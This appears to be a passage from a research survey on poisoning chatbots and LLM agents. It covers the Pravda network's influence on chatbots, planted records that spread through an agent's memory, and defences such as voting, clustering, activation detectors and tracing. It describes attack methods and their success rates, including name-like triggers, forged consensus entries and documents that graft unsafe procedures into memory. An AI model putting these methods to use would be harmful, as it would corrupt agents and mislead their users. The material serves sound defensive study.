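The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Counting pages therefore greatly overstates the number of original sources.

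NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of replies, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in 18% (infoDOCKET, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately influencing chatbots, a tactic others call LLM grooming.

A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one of several conflicting reports. The paper also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. But its own test was small, with each prompt accounting for 32 of the 416 responses,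 so a different choice of 13 prompts could have changed the result considerably.

Nearly all the chatbots' citations of the Pravda network came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched its stories and that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce. This explanation is compatible with grooming, although they treat it as an alternative. In a data void, few reliable pages compete with the planted ones for the top results, so the model may see nothing that contradicts them. Zou and colleagues gained the same advantage by planting five passages for a system that retrieved five. The reply itself acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose.

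Later audits also gave very different rates, largely because they asked different questions. The Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about seven in ten answers. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

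| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the network | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Mix of broad and narrow claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | One outlet's claims | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with scarce coverage | 70% and 71% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because GDI counted contested claims as well as false ones and the audits used different models. Still, the highest rate came from the audit limited to poorly covered topics, as the data-void explanation predicts.

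The overall risk appears low in the largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), for which they built an automated system to test chatbots at scale. They argue that earlier audits used too few questions to support their conclusions. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than those audits suggested, especially in answer to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. This is consistent with GDI's result, because a problem confined to obscure topics can be severe there and still rare overall.

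So chatbots in public use have repeated false claims that the network spread, which goes further than any of the laboratory attacks. The harm is less certain, because researchers wrote the audit questions and didn't measure how often ordinary users ask such things or whether they believe the answers. The audits also can't show that the chatbots repeated the claims because there were many copies. Dahal and Xiong could remove their planted passages and run the same query again. A similar test on the open web would compare a chatbot's answers when it can find all of the network's pages, only one copy of each story, or none of them. If one copy worked as well as hundreds, the lack of honest coverage would matter far more than the number of copies.

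## How does a poisoned example persist in an agent's memory?

A RAG system only reads from its store, so a false page in it doesn't multiply. An agent with a memory also writes to it, and one bad record can lead to others long after the attacker has gone. Srivastava and He describe the cycle for an agent that learns from its past tasks:

1. When a request $q$ arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records from its memory $\mathcal{M}$. Each record pairs an old request $q_i$ with the steps $R_i$ that the agent took.
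2. These records enter the input as demonstrations, and the agent works out its own steps $R_q$ for the new request.
3. The agent, or a separate check, judges whether the task succeeded.
4. If it did, the agent adds the new pair to its memory: $\mathcal{M} \leftarrow \mathcal{M} \cup \{(q, R_q)\}$.

Suppose someone plants a record in which the shop's agent issues a refund without checking the order date. The agent imitates it for the next customer, the customer gets the money, and the task looks like a success. The memory now holds a second bad record, which the agent wrote itself and which has a real success label. A judge that looks only at the outcome can't detect that the agent skipped the date check.

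Xiong and colleagues described error propagation, which is the same cycle without an attacker. Their driving agent's planned route always differs a little from the best one, so every record it stores contains some error. When the researchers stored the correct route instead, the agent immediately performed better under every storage rule they compared.

### How one bad record can become a majority

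Copying by itself doesn't favour the bad record. Suppose the memory holds ten refund records, one of them bad, and for each new request the agent imitates one record at random and stores the result. The first new record has a 1 in 10 chance of being bad, so the expected share of bad records stays at 10%, as it does at every later step. The share varies by chance in any single run, but bad records gain a lasting majority in only about one run in 500.

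So the attacker needs an advantage somewhere in the cycle, and retrieval is an obvious place to get one. Suppose the agent retrieves five records, and the planted record resembles typical refund requests so closely that it and its copies always rank above the legitimate ones. Suppose also that the agent's chance of imitating a bad record equals the share of bad records among the five.

| Bad records among the five | Chance of imitating one | Average number of tasks so far |
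|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 10.4 |

The bad records make up a majority of the five records the agent retrieves after 7.5 tasks on average, and all five after about ten. By then the memory holds about 20 refund records, so the agent retrieves only bad records even though they are just a quarter of the total.

The judge affects how long this takes. If it accepts a share $a$ of the bad runs, the average number of tasks before there are $m$ bad records is

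$$\sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \frac{5}{j\,a}$$

The majority takes 7.5 tasks to form without a judge, 15 with a judge that rejects half of the bad runs, and 75 with one that rejects nine in ten.

The wording of the copies matters at least as much. The agent stores each copy under the new customer's request, which may not resemble future requests as closely as the attacker's text does. If the planted record always keeps one of the five places but its copies rank no better than legitimate records, together they take about 90 tasks to fill half of the places on average.

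### Has anyone measured this growth?

No experiment seems to have tracked a planted demonstration until its imitations outnumbered the uncorrupted records. The closest is *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which planted an instruction instead of an example. The instruction asked for an extra action, such as sending a particular email or transferring $10. It appeared in one tool result in the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks for up to 35 sessions.

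The researchers distinguished records written in the first session from poisoned records that appeared or changed later. They left retrieved text out of what the agent saved, so retrieving an old record could not by itself create a copy.

The table shows results for five memory systems. The first column of figures, measured with GPT-5.6-Luna, is the share of poisoned retrievals that included at least one newer copy. The other columns show the share of all later tasks in which each model did what the attacker wanted.

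| Memory system | Retrievals with newer copies | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 63% | 44% | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| Letta | 54% | 46% | 5% | 35% | 15% |
| Memora | 52% | 30% | 49% | 39% | 32% |
| Mem0 | 46% | 21% | 2% | 16% | 7% |
| Graphiti | 37% | 9% | 0.3% | 3% | 2% |

So planted content spreads to new records in every system. These figures are for instructions that an automated search tuned to each memory system. With untuned instructions, 18% to 40% of poisoned retrievals included newer copies. Each retrieval counts once in the first column, however many copies it includes, so the column doesn't show whether the copies ever outnumbered the legitimate records.

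The results depended heavily on the memory system. Graphiti stored the planted text in almost every run, but it retrieves short statements of fact extracted from each session, and these often left out the instruction. The results also varied by model. With Letta, GPT-5.4-mini received the poisoned text in 82% of later tasks but acted on it in only 5%. Most of the other models had lower rates than GPT-5.6-Luna, perhaps partly because the search had targeted GPT-5.6-Luna.

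Other results in the same study are evidence against runaway growth. If the copies kept spreading, the share of affected tasks should have risen over time. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed all four kinds of work, that share fell in every system except Letta. Letta's share stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta puts a block of core memory into every input.

When the memory started with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the agent followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, which had the highest rate, the agent still took the attacker's intended action at least once in 45% of runs.

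A copied refund procedure might spread more easily than these instructions. The email or transfer was an extra action unrelated to most of the tasks, whereas a record of a refund issued without a date check is relevant to every later refund.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) counted the copies of a planted text in an agent's memory. They gave the agent 300 tasks that each led it to a web page the attacker controlled. Afterward, about 240 of the 3,000 entries in its database (8%) were copies of the planted text, as were about 23 of the top 50 entries (46%) it retrieved for unrelated tasks. But the agent had read the attacker's page repeatedly, so these copies aren't evidence of growth by imitation. Torres and colleagues object that simply removing duplicates from the memory would have defeated the attack.

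The same study also tested a memory that keeps only the most recent text. The planted text contained an instruction to reopen the attacker's page on every task, so it was still in memory after 20 rounds. Summarising the history protected the agent much better than discarding old text. The agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks when it stored its raw history, but in only 3% to 15% when it stored lessons drawn from that history.

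Summaries can preserve mistakes even without an attacker. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that draw general rules from past tasks. A mistaken rule leads to mistaken actions, and the agent may later draw the same rule from the record of those actions. The paper calls this error reproduction.

In their tests, agents did better when they used a rule once and discarded it than when they stored it. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. These results are consistent with error reproduction but don't prove it, because a stored rule that didn't suit the next task would also hurt performance. The researchers report only associations between earlier and later rules.

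Their account also implies that deleting the planted record isn't enough to clean up after an attack, because the records that the agent wrote under its influence remain unchanged. Someone would have to find those as well, and they look like the agent's ordinary work.

### What the attacker has to control

AgentPoison, the triggered attack from 2024 mentioned earlier, needs the most access because the attacker has to write directly to the memory store. MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only ordinary queries. The attacker asks the agent questions with added reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, then gradually shortens the questions until the stored record looks normal.

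MINJA works only if the attacker and the victim share the agent's memory. Wang and colleagues say this is increasingly common in workplaces, where one assistant serves a whole Slack channel and remembers what its members write. They also note that MINJA needs separate poisoned text for each question it targets.

Both attacks work less well when the memory doesn't store text word for word. In many newer systems, a model picks out the important facts and rewrites them. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues delivered both attacks and one of their own through conversation to personal, medical and financial agents. The table gives the range of success rates across the three agents. An attack succeeded when the agent gave the attacker's answer to a query containing the trigger or, for MINJA, to a targeted question.

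| Attack | Stored word for word | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

The memory systems often dropped AgentPoison's trigger as noise, reworded it, or stored it separately from the false content. They also tended to drop steps from MINJA's chain of reasoning or split it into separate entries. The chain was also easy to notice, because the personal agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 46% when memories were stored word for word.

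MemPoison gets around the rewriting by using a trigger that looks like a name, which models tend to preserve, and placing it in a sentence that ties it to the false content. Wang and colleagues had an incentive to make the older attacks look weak by comparison, but the failures they describe are what one would expect from a system that rewrites its input.

One planted record with such a trigger among 7,000 benign ones was the top result more than 95% of the time. The attack also still succeeded at least 90% of the time after 40 more rounds of conversation, whether the memory merged, updated or deleted old entries.

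The success of a memory attack can depend more on which system writes the memory than on which one reads it. When a separate system wrote the records and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from them, MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent where Claude also decided what to store, the attack succeeded 12% of the time, and only 20% of the attempts got into memory. The two tests differ in other ways, but Claude apparently resisted the false content much better when deciding what to store than when answering from stored records.

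### A document with planted successes

MemoryGraft, the December 2025 attack by Srivastava and He, most resembles the refund example because it plants records of supposedly successful tasks. It requires only a document that the agent will read, such as a software project's README file, and needs neither write access nor a trigger. The attack targeted DataInterpreter, an agent from the MetaGPT framework that writes and runs data-analysis code, with GPT-4o as its model.

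The document set up a memory of 110 records. A hundred of them showed sensible ways to clean and analyse data. The other ten showed unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation and marking it as passed, but were labelled as validated and safe. Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, 23 of them poisoned. The poisoned records therefore made up 9% of the memory but 48% of the records retrieved.

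This agent retrieves the three best matches by wording and the three best by embedding, so a poisoned record has to rank highly on only one of the two lists. The ten planted records also covered common tasks, which gave them an advantage over genuine records on narrower subjects.

The experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He conclude that the poisoned records led the agent to adopt unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often it did so. They also didn't let the agent write new records and later retrieve them, so the 48% reflects only the records the attacker planted. It is a rough estimate, since the test used 12 hand-written requests and a small memory. In a store with thousands of honest records, the planted ones would face more competition for retrieval.

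The attack also requires the agent to run code in the document, which builds the poisoned memory. An attacker who can get an agent to run code could often do damage directly, but poisoning the memory makes the attack persist, because the records stay available in later sessions and to other users of the same store.

### From a planted memory to an action

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attack in which the attacker controls only a document or web page that the user asks an assistant to process. The attacker tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers tested six models and measured each stage of the attack separately.

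Storage varied most. When the model decided what to remember, GPT-5.4 stored 97% of the planted memories meant to change an agent's actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. A model's rate can also change with the format of its documents and memory tools. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when these were presented in the style of Claude's or Gemini's system instead of OpenAI's.

The researchers then mixed planted memories with ordinary ones and gave the agents new tasks, half of which were related to the planted memory. The table gives the range across the six models for agent tasks.

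| Stage | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Memory affects behaviour, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| All stages together, including storage | 3–66% | 0–5% |

In related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on retrieved memories least often (60%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often (89%). The overall rate of 3% is presumably Sonnet's, since Sonnet seldom stored the memory. Once a false memory is stored, even Sonnet is quite likely to act on it, which fits the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in Hermes Agent.

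The overall rates were higher for memories meant to change how an assistant talks, for example by giving it a false preference or belief. They ranged from 41% to 74% in related conversations and were at most 1% in unrelated ones. A false memory can therefore go unused for a long time and still take effect when a related subject comes up.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the target memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the results show that the attack works on deployed products but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

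### Procedures, facts and preferences

Of these attacks, MemoryGraft is the clearest example of planting procedures in an agent's memory. The others mostly used instructions, false facts or invented preferences, so their results may not hold for procedures.

An attacker who wants to steal refunds could plant a false fact, such as a wrong account number for a customer, or a false preference, such as that the customer likes refunds as gift cards sent to a new email address. Both apply to one customer, and a correct entry could replace them. A planted procedure in which the agent skips the date check applies to everyone who asks for a refund. There may be no single entry that corrects it, only other records in which the agent did check the date.

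Poisoned procedures and poisoned facts also spread differently. Each time the agent imitates a procedure, it produces another example of it. When an agent uses a false account number, it produces a payment record that repeats the number but doesn't confirm it. The repetition may still help the attacker, since *MemoryDojo* suggests that several poisoned records together can make an instruction look like an established requirement. For facts, at least, this would fit the repetition bias that Kurfalı and Östling measured.

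However, agents may give past examples less authority than stored facts. Torres and colleagues sent planted messages to agents with five kinds of memory. One kind, ExpeL, stores records of past attempts, while the others mainly store facts and conversations. ExpeL was the least vulnerable overall. It acted on the planted content in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model, compared with an average of about 60% for all the agents. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL treats its memories as earlier examples rather than as authoritative facts.

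That explanation is plausible, but the planted items were emails and calendar invitations rather than worked examples, so the test doesn't show how ExpeL would handle a planted procedure. ExpeL also wasn't generally hard to mislead, since it followed direct prompt injections 92% of the time, while most other agents almost never did. The experiments by Xiong and colleagues give more reason for concern, because their agents closely copied stored procedures that were wrong.

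### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known reports from outside the laboratory are about planted preferences. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team published "Manipulating AI memory for profit", about what the team calls AI recommendation poisoning. In this attack, someone plants a memory that makes an assistant favour a particular company or product, for commercial gain. Pulipaka and colleagues cite this report and a 2025 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks as evidence that planted recommendations and malicious web pages can corrupt memory in realistic settings.

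*MemoryDojo* also cites a May 2026 report by the security company Socket on TrapDoor, a cryptocurrency-stealing program that spread through 34 software packages. It lists the report among threat reports that show how a single exposure can turn into lasting behaviour.

These reports are better evidence that people want to manipulate what assistants remember than of how often they succeed. Recommendation poisoning also plants preferences, so it provides little evidence about planted procedures.

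## Can a system outvote or filter out poisoned examples?

An attacker who plants a bad item usually can't remove the good ones, so one defence is to compare the items and distrust whatever disagrees with the rest. The system doesn't need a record of where each item came from. This defence works well when there are only one or two bad items among many good ones that answer the question, and much less well otherwise.

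### One vote per passage

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which keeps the retrieved passages apart:

1. The system retrieves the passages as usual, ten by default.
2. It gives the model one passage at a time with the question and collects ten separate answers. The model can reply "I don't know" if the passage is no help.
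3. It combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, the most common one wins.

A planted passage can then change only one of the ten answers, however persuasive it is. In the diamond sums, one multiplication example was often enough to mislead the models that Jiao and colleagues tested. The same method would give that example one vote against seven, though this is speculative because Xiang and colleagues tested passages, not worked examples.

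Suppose a customer asks whether a shop's refund period is 14 or 30 days, the right answer is 14, and the attacker gets three passages into the top ten. These push out the three lowest-ranked honest passages, leaving seven. If $v_1$ of the honest passages vote for the leading answer and $v_2$ for the runner-up, $k'$ poisoned passages can't change the result when

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

If the honest passages produce six votes for 14 and one for 30, the lead is five, and the attacker's three extra votes for 30 only narrow the count to six against four. If the honest votes split five to two, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee. Abstentions make the condition easier to meet. If the honest passages produce four votes for 14 and three replies of "I don't know", 14 still wins, because the attacker can get only three votes for 30.

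When all ten passages vote between two possible answers, the right answer needs votes from at least six unpoisoned passages to win, however many passages are poisoned. The last column below assumes that each unpoisoned passage independently leads to the right answer 80% of the time.

| Poisoned passages | Honest passages left | Honest votes needed | Chance of a guaranteed right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
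| 0 | 10 | 6 | 97% |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 91% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 58% |

If four of the ten passages are poisoned, a correct answer is guaranteed only if all six honest passages are right. If five are poisoned, there is no guarantee. The answer may still be right without one, for example if the attacker's passages are badly written.

An operator can see the ten votes but can't tell which passages are poisoned. If at most three are poisoned and one answer leads by more than three votes, that answer must also lead among the unpoisoned passages.

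Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are different strings. Xiang and colleagues tried two solutions. One collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that occur in enough of them, and has the model answer from the keywords alone. At the default settings with ten usable answers, a keyword must occur in at least two, so it takes two planted passages to introduce one. The other solution runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives to each possible next token, so no passage can add more than 1 to a token's total.

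RobustRAG was tested on questions that each came with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. It guaranteed the right answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B. The guarantee holds whatever text the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For questions with short free-text answers, it covered only 26% to 38%.

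Actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case. Planted falsehoods succeeded on 37% to 80% of short-answer questions without the defence and 3% to 15% with it. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy on these questions by at most 7 percentage points, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

### When voting fails

The condition for a guarantee is not met when the attacker controls most of the retrieved passages, as in *PoisonedRAG*. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, measured how the damage grows with the share of poisoned passages. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, including for their own defence, TrustRAG.

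| Share of documents poisoned | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

RobustRAG failed on nearly half the questions when 40% of the documents were poisoned, even though honest documents still outnumbered poisoned ones. This is probably because many honest documents don't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer. If only one of three honest documents contains the answer, two poisoned ones outvote it.

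Voting also fails when a question takes more than one passage to answer. To say which of two singers was born first, a model may need a passage about each, and with either passage alone it should reply "I don't know". RobustRAG can group neighbouring passages, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three give four votes, and two poisoned passages in different groups can force a tie. The two passages the model needs may also end up in different groups. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

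In Zhou and colleagues' tests without an attack, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several articles. Accuracy also fell from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions, so the need for several documents can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues were testing RobustRAG as a competitor to their own method, and their results are much worse than those of Xiang and colleagues. The reported running times also differ. Zhou and colleagues counted 11 model calls per question and found that RobustRAG took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG, perhaps because they didn't run the calls in parallel.

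Similarly, no single worked example can show both halves of the diamond rule, which switches to multiplication above 100. A system that processes each example separately therefore loses much of the benefit of having several.

### Filtering by similarity and asking the model

TrustRAG assumes that planted documents resemble each other, because an attacker writes them for the same question and the same false answer. It sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by their embeddings and checks whether either is suspiciously tight. Before discarding a cluster, it checks how much wording the documents share, to avoid throwing out a legitimate document whose embedding is close to a planted one's.

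This step can't catch a single planted document, because it has no others to resemble. In that case, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 50% of Natural Questions items with Llama-3.1-8B when filtering was the only defense. Most of the protection against a single document comes from the second stage, in which the model writes down relevant information from its training, groups the documents that agree, discards those that seem malicious or irrelevant, and chooses between the information it wrote down and the remaining documents.

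With both stages, the attack succeeded on 9% of questions, compared with 73% without a defence. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 39% to 4%. When there was no attack, the defence also raised Llama's accuracy from 71% to 82%. It required three model calls and took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

The second assumption is that the model already knows the answer, or at least enough to recognise a false one. The defence probably relied heavily on the model's own knowledge, because Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions was 83% when all the documents were poisoned and 82% when none were. Llama answered 70% of these questions correctly with no documents. The model's knowledge may not explain everything, because accuracy on HotpotQA was 67% with all the documents poisoned but only 38% with no documents.

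A model's training doesn't tell it a shop's refund period or last week's election result, so TrustRAG's second stage has little to check the retrieved documents against. People most need retrieval for questions like these. If the model learned the old refund period in training, it may even reject the document that correctly gives the new one.

Zhou and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who adapts by varying the style and reasoning of the planted documents. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the attack succeeded on only 1% to 9% of questions. But they varied the documents by changing the prompts that generated them, and didn't search for texts that would get past the defence. They also didn't test passages like CorruptRAG's, which give the model a reason to disregard its existing knowledge.

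Filtering out odd-looking text is even weaker. Some defences measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, but Zhou and colleagues found that the scores of honest and planted documents overlapped considerably. Wang and colleagues report that MemPoison, an attack on agent memory, also remained effective against perplexity filters and paraphrasing.

### Detecting a poisoned answer from inside the model

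A defence can also check the answer instead of the documents. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) do this in *RevPRAG* using the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the last input token, in every layer, for correct answers and for answers that followed a planted falsehood. They then trained a small neural network to place activations from the same type of answer close together. To check a new answer, the system finds the most similar labelled case and gives the answer the same label.

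RevPRAG doesn't need a majority of honest passages, but it does need labelled examples of poisoned answers and access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers of a closed model don't have. Across five open models and three sets of questions, it caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. It caught about the same share when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. The check itself takes about two milliseconds.

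If a system withheld every flagged answer, at most 3% of the successful attacks in this test would reach users. False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are poisoned and RevPRAG flags all 10, along with 1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in 11 would be right.

The detector may also have learned to detect the planted text in the inputs that produced poisoned answers, rather than the model being misled by it. On HotpotQA, most attacks could be detected from the text alone. A comparison method that uses a separate classifier to look for falsehoods in the retrieved content caught 95.6% of attacks with 1.8% false alarms, almost the same as RevPRAG's 97.3% and 1.7%.

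Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on planted text generated in three ways, but not against an attacker trying to fool the detector. RevPRAG also can't identify which passage was planted or supply a better answer.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can search for the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced the first such system for RAG, called RAGForensics. It has a language model inspect batches of retrieved text for poison. A later system, RAGOrigin, appears in *Who Taught the Lie?* by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) and works in three steps:

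1. It ranks the store's texts by similarity to the question and gives the model five at a time. It stops when half of the batches tried so far no longer produce the reported answer. If the first batch produces it and the second doesn't, the search ends with ten suspects. If the first two produce it and the next two don't, there are 20.
2. It scores each suspect on its similarity to the question, how well it helps a second model predict the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
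3. It splits the suspects into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

The search goes beyond the five texts the model read because an attacker may have planted more. If only those five were deleted, the next five could take their place and lead the model to the same falsehood.

The researchers tested RAGOrigin on 15 attacks, including three they designed to evade it, and report that it consistently identified the responsible texts. Without a defence, the nine main attacks in the study succeeded on 69% to 99% of Natural Questions items. The researchers also found that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between the planted text and the answer. Tracing runs only after a complaint, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or slow down ordinary answers, but it also doesn't protect the first person who gets the false answer.

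*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact characters in a retrieved text that explain the answer, so that an operator could remove them and keep the rest.

Tracing can succeed where voting fails, even when planted texts fill the entire top five, because it starts with a report from outside the store that the answer is wrong. *Who Taught the Lie?* assumes that this report is honest. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and the same scores would then point to the legitimate texts that support it.

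### Comparing what an agent's memories suggest

A stored record can look harmless until an agent applies it to a particular task. In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries when they checked each one alone. Their defence instead compares what the agent would do with each memory:

1. The agent retrieves several related memories for the task.
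2. For each memory, a model explains how it would apply to the task, then reduces the explanation to a short chain of steps.
3. The system scores how far each chain differs from the others and drops the memories whose chains differ too much.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with these lessons and makes it reconsider if it finds a match.

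Suppose a shop's agent retrieves five refund records. Four lead to "check the order date, then refund" and one leads to "refund immediately". The system drops the odd one and saves its reasoning as an example of a mistake. If the agent never acts on the bad record, it doesn't produce new copies of that record that could later form a majority.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95%. The reduction was over 97% in an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and over 60% for indirect attacks, in which the attacker gets the agent itself to store the bad record. They also report that A-MemGuard kept higher accuracy on ordinary tasks than the other defences they compared. Its main extra computation is a piece of reasoning for every retrieved memory.

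A-MemGuard assumes that most of the agent's memory is honest, but its result depends more on which records the agent retrieves. In the MemoryGraft test, about half of the retrieved records were poisoned, and comparing two good records with two bad ones gives no majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) nevertheless counts MemoryGraft among the attacks that A-MemGuard can handle. It reports that A-MemGuard fails against the paper's own attack, FARMA, which adds forged entries that agree with each other until they become the consensus. The paper also proposes a rival defence, which could bias its assessment, but one would expect this failure because FARMA breaks the assumption that most of the memory is honest.

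Some agents, such as Xiong and colleagues' driving agent, retrieve too few records to compare. When *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for a benchmark, it had to skip the check whenever there was only one record. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't apply to memories that store facts, such as a colleague's email address, because these don't contain comparable chains of reasoning.

ShadowMem, previously called MAGE, keeps a separate record of safety-relevant events while an agent works and uses it to judge the next action. However, *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes memory poisoning from the defence's scope.

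### What agreement can't settle

Suppose a store contains seven records that support one answer and three that support another, and an attacker wrote either the three or the seven. If the texts are identical in both cases, any method that looks only at the texts will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Voting resolves this by assuming that attackers are in the minority. TrustRAG also uses the model's prior, and tracing uses a person's complaint. Without any of these, a better model wouldn't help, because the texts don't show which records the attacker wrote. Xiang and colleagues make the same point about people, who couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone if malicious ones outnumbered useful ones.

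The assumption also fails without an attacker, such as when the shop shortens its refund period and last Tuesday's refusal contradicts seven older approvals. A majority vote would approve the next late refund. A-MemGuard could do worse, because it might drop the refusal and save the reasoning behind it as a lesson, which would make the agent reconsider the next time it correctly planned to refuse. A threshold loose enough to keep the refusal would probably also let through a planted record that differed from the others by about as much.

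A system also can't tell from similarity alone whether passages are poisoned. Ten near-identical passages may come from one attacker or from ten newspapers that printed the same correct press release. Plain voting counts them as ten pieces of evidence instead of one, while a filter that removes tight clusters may discard all ten.

*MemLineage* (2026) argues that filters that inspect retrieved text also can't reliably catch an agent's own summary of a planted document, because nothing in its content distinguishes it from a harmless summary.

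A system can use information that the texts lack by weighting items by source or, as ReliabilityRAG does, by search rank. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, the information stored about each entry. Seven records that agree are much weaker evidence if the same account added all of them within a minute.

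## How can a system weigh examples by where they came from?

If a store records who supplied each item (its provenance), a system can count sources instead of items. Each independent source gets a weight that depends on how often it is right, and all the copies from one source count once. For a choice between two rules with equal priors, where source $s$ is right with probability $p_s$, the odds for addition are

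$$\prod_{s \text{ shows add}} \frac{p_s}{1-p_s} \;\Big/ \prod_{s \text{ shows mult}} \frac{p_s}{1-p_s}$$

This is the earlier Bayesian calculation, except that each source has its own error rate and contributes one factor in total instead of one per line.

### Five copies against two trusted sources

Suppose two textbooks each contain an example in which ◇ means addition, and an unknown website has posted 3 ◇ 4 = 12 five times. Multiplication wins a plain vote by five to two. Now suppose textbooks are right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and unknown websites 75% (odds of 3 to 1). If every copy counts, multiplication still wins, by $3^5 = 243$ to $9^2 = 81$. If the website counts only once, addition wins by 81 to 3. In this case, counting copies once matters more than the weights.

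| What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|
| One unknown website with five copies | 27 to 1 for addition |
| Five unknown websites with one copy each | 3 to 1 for multiplication |
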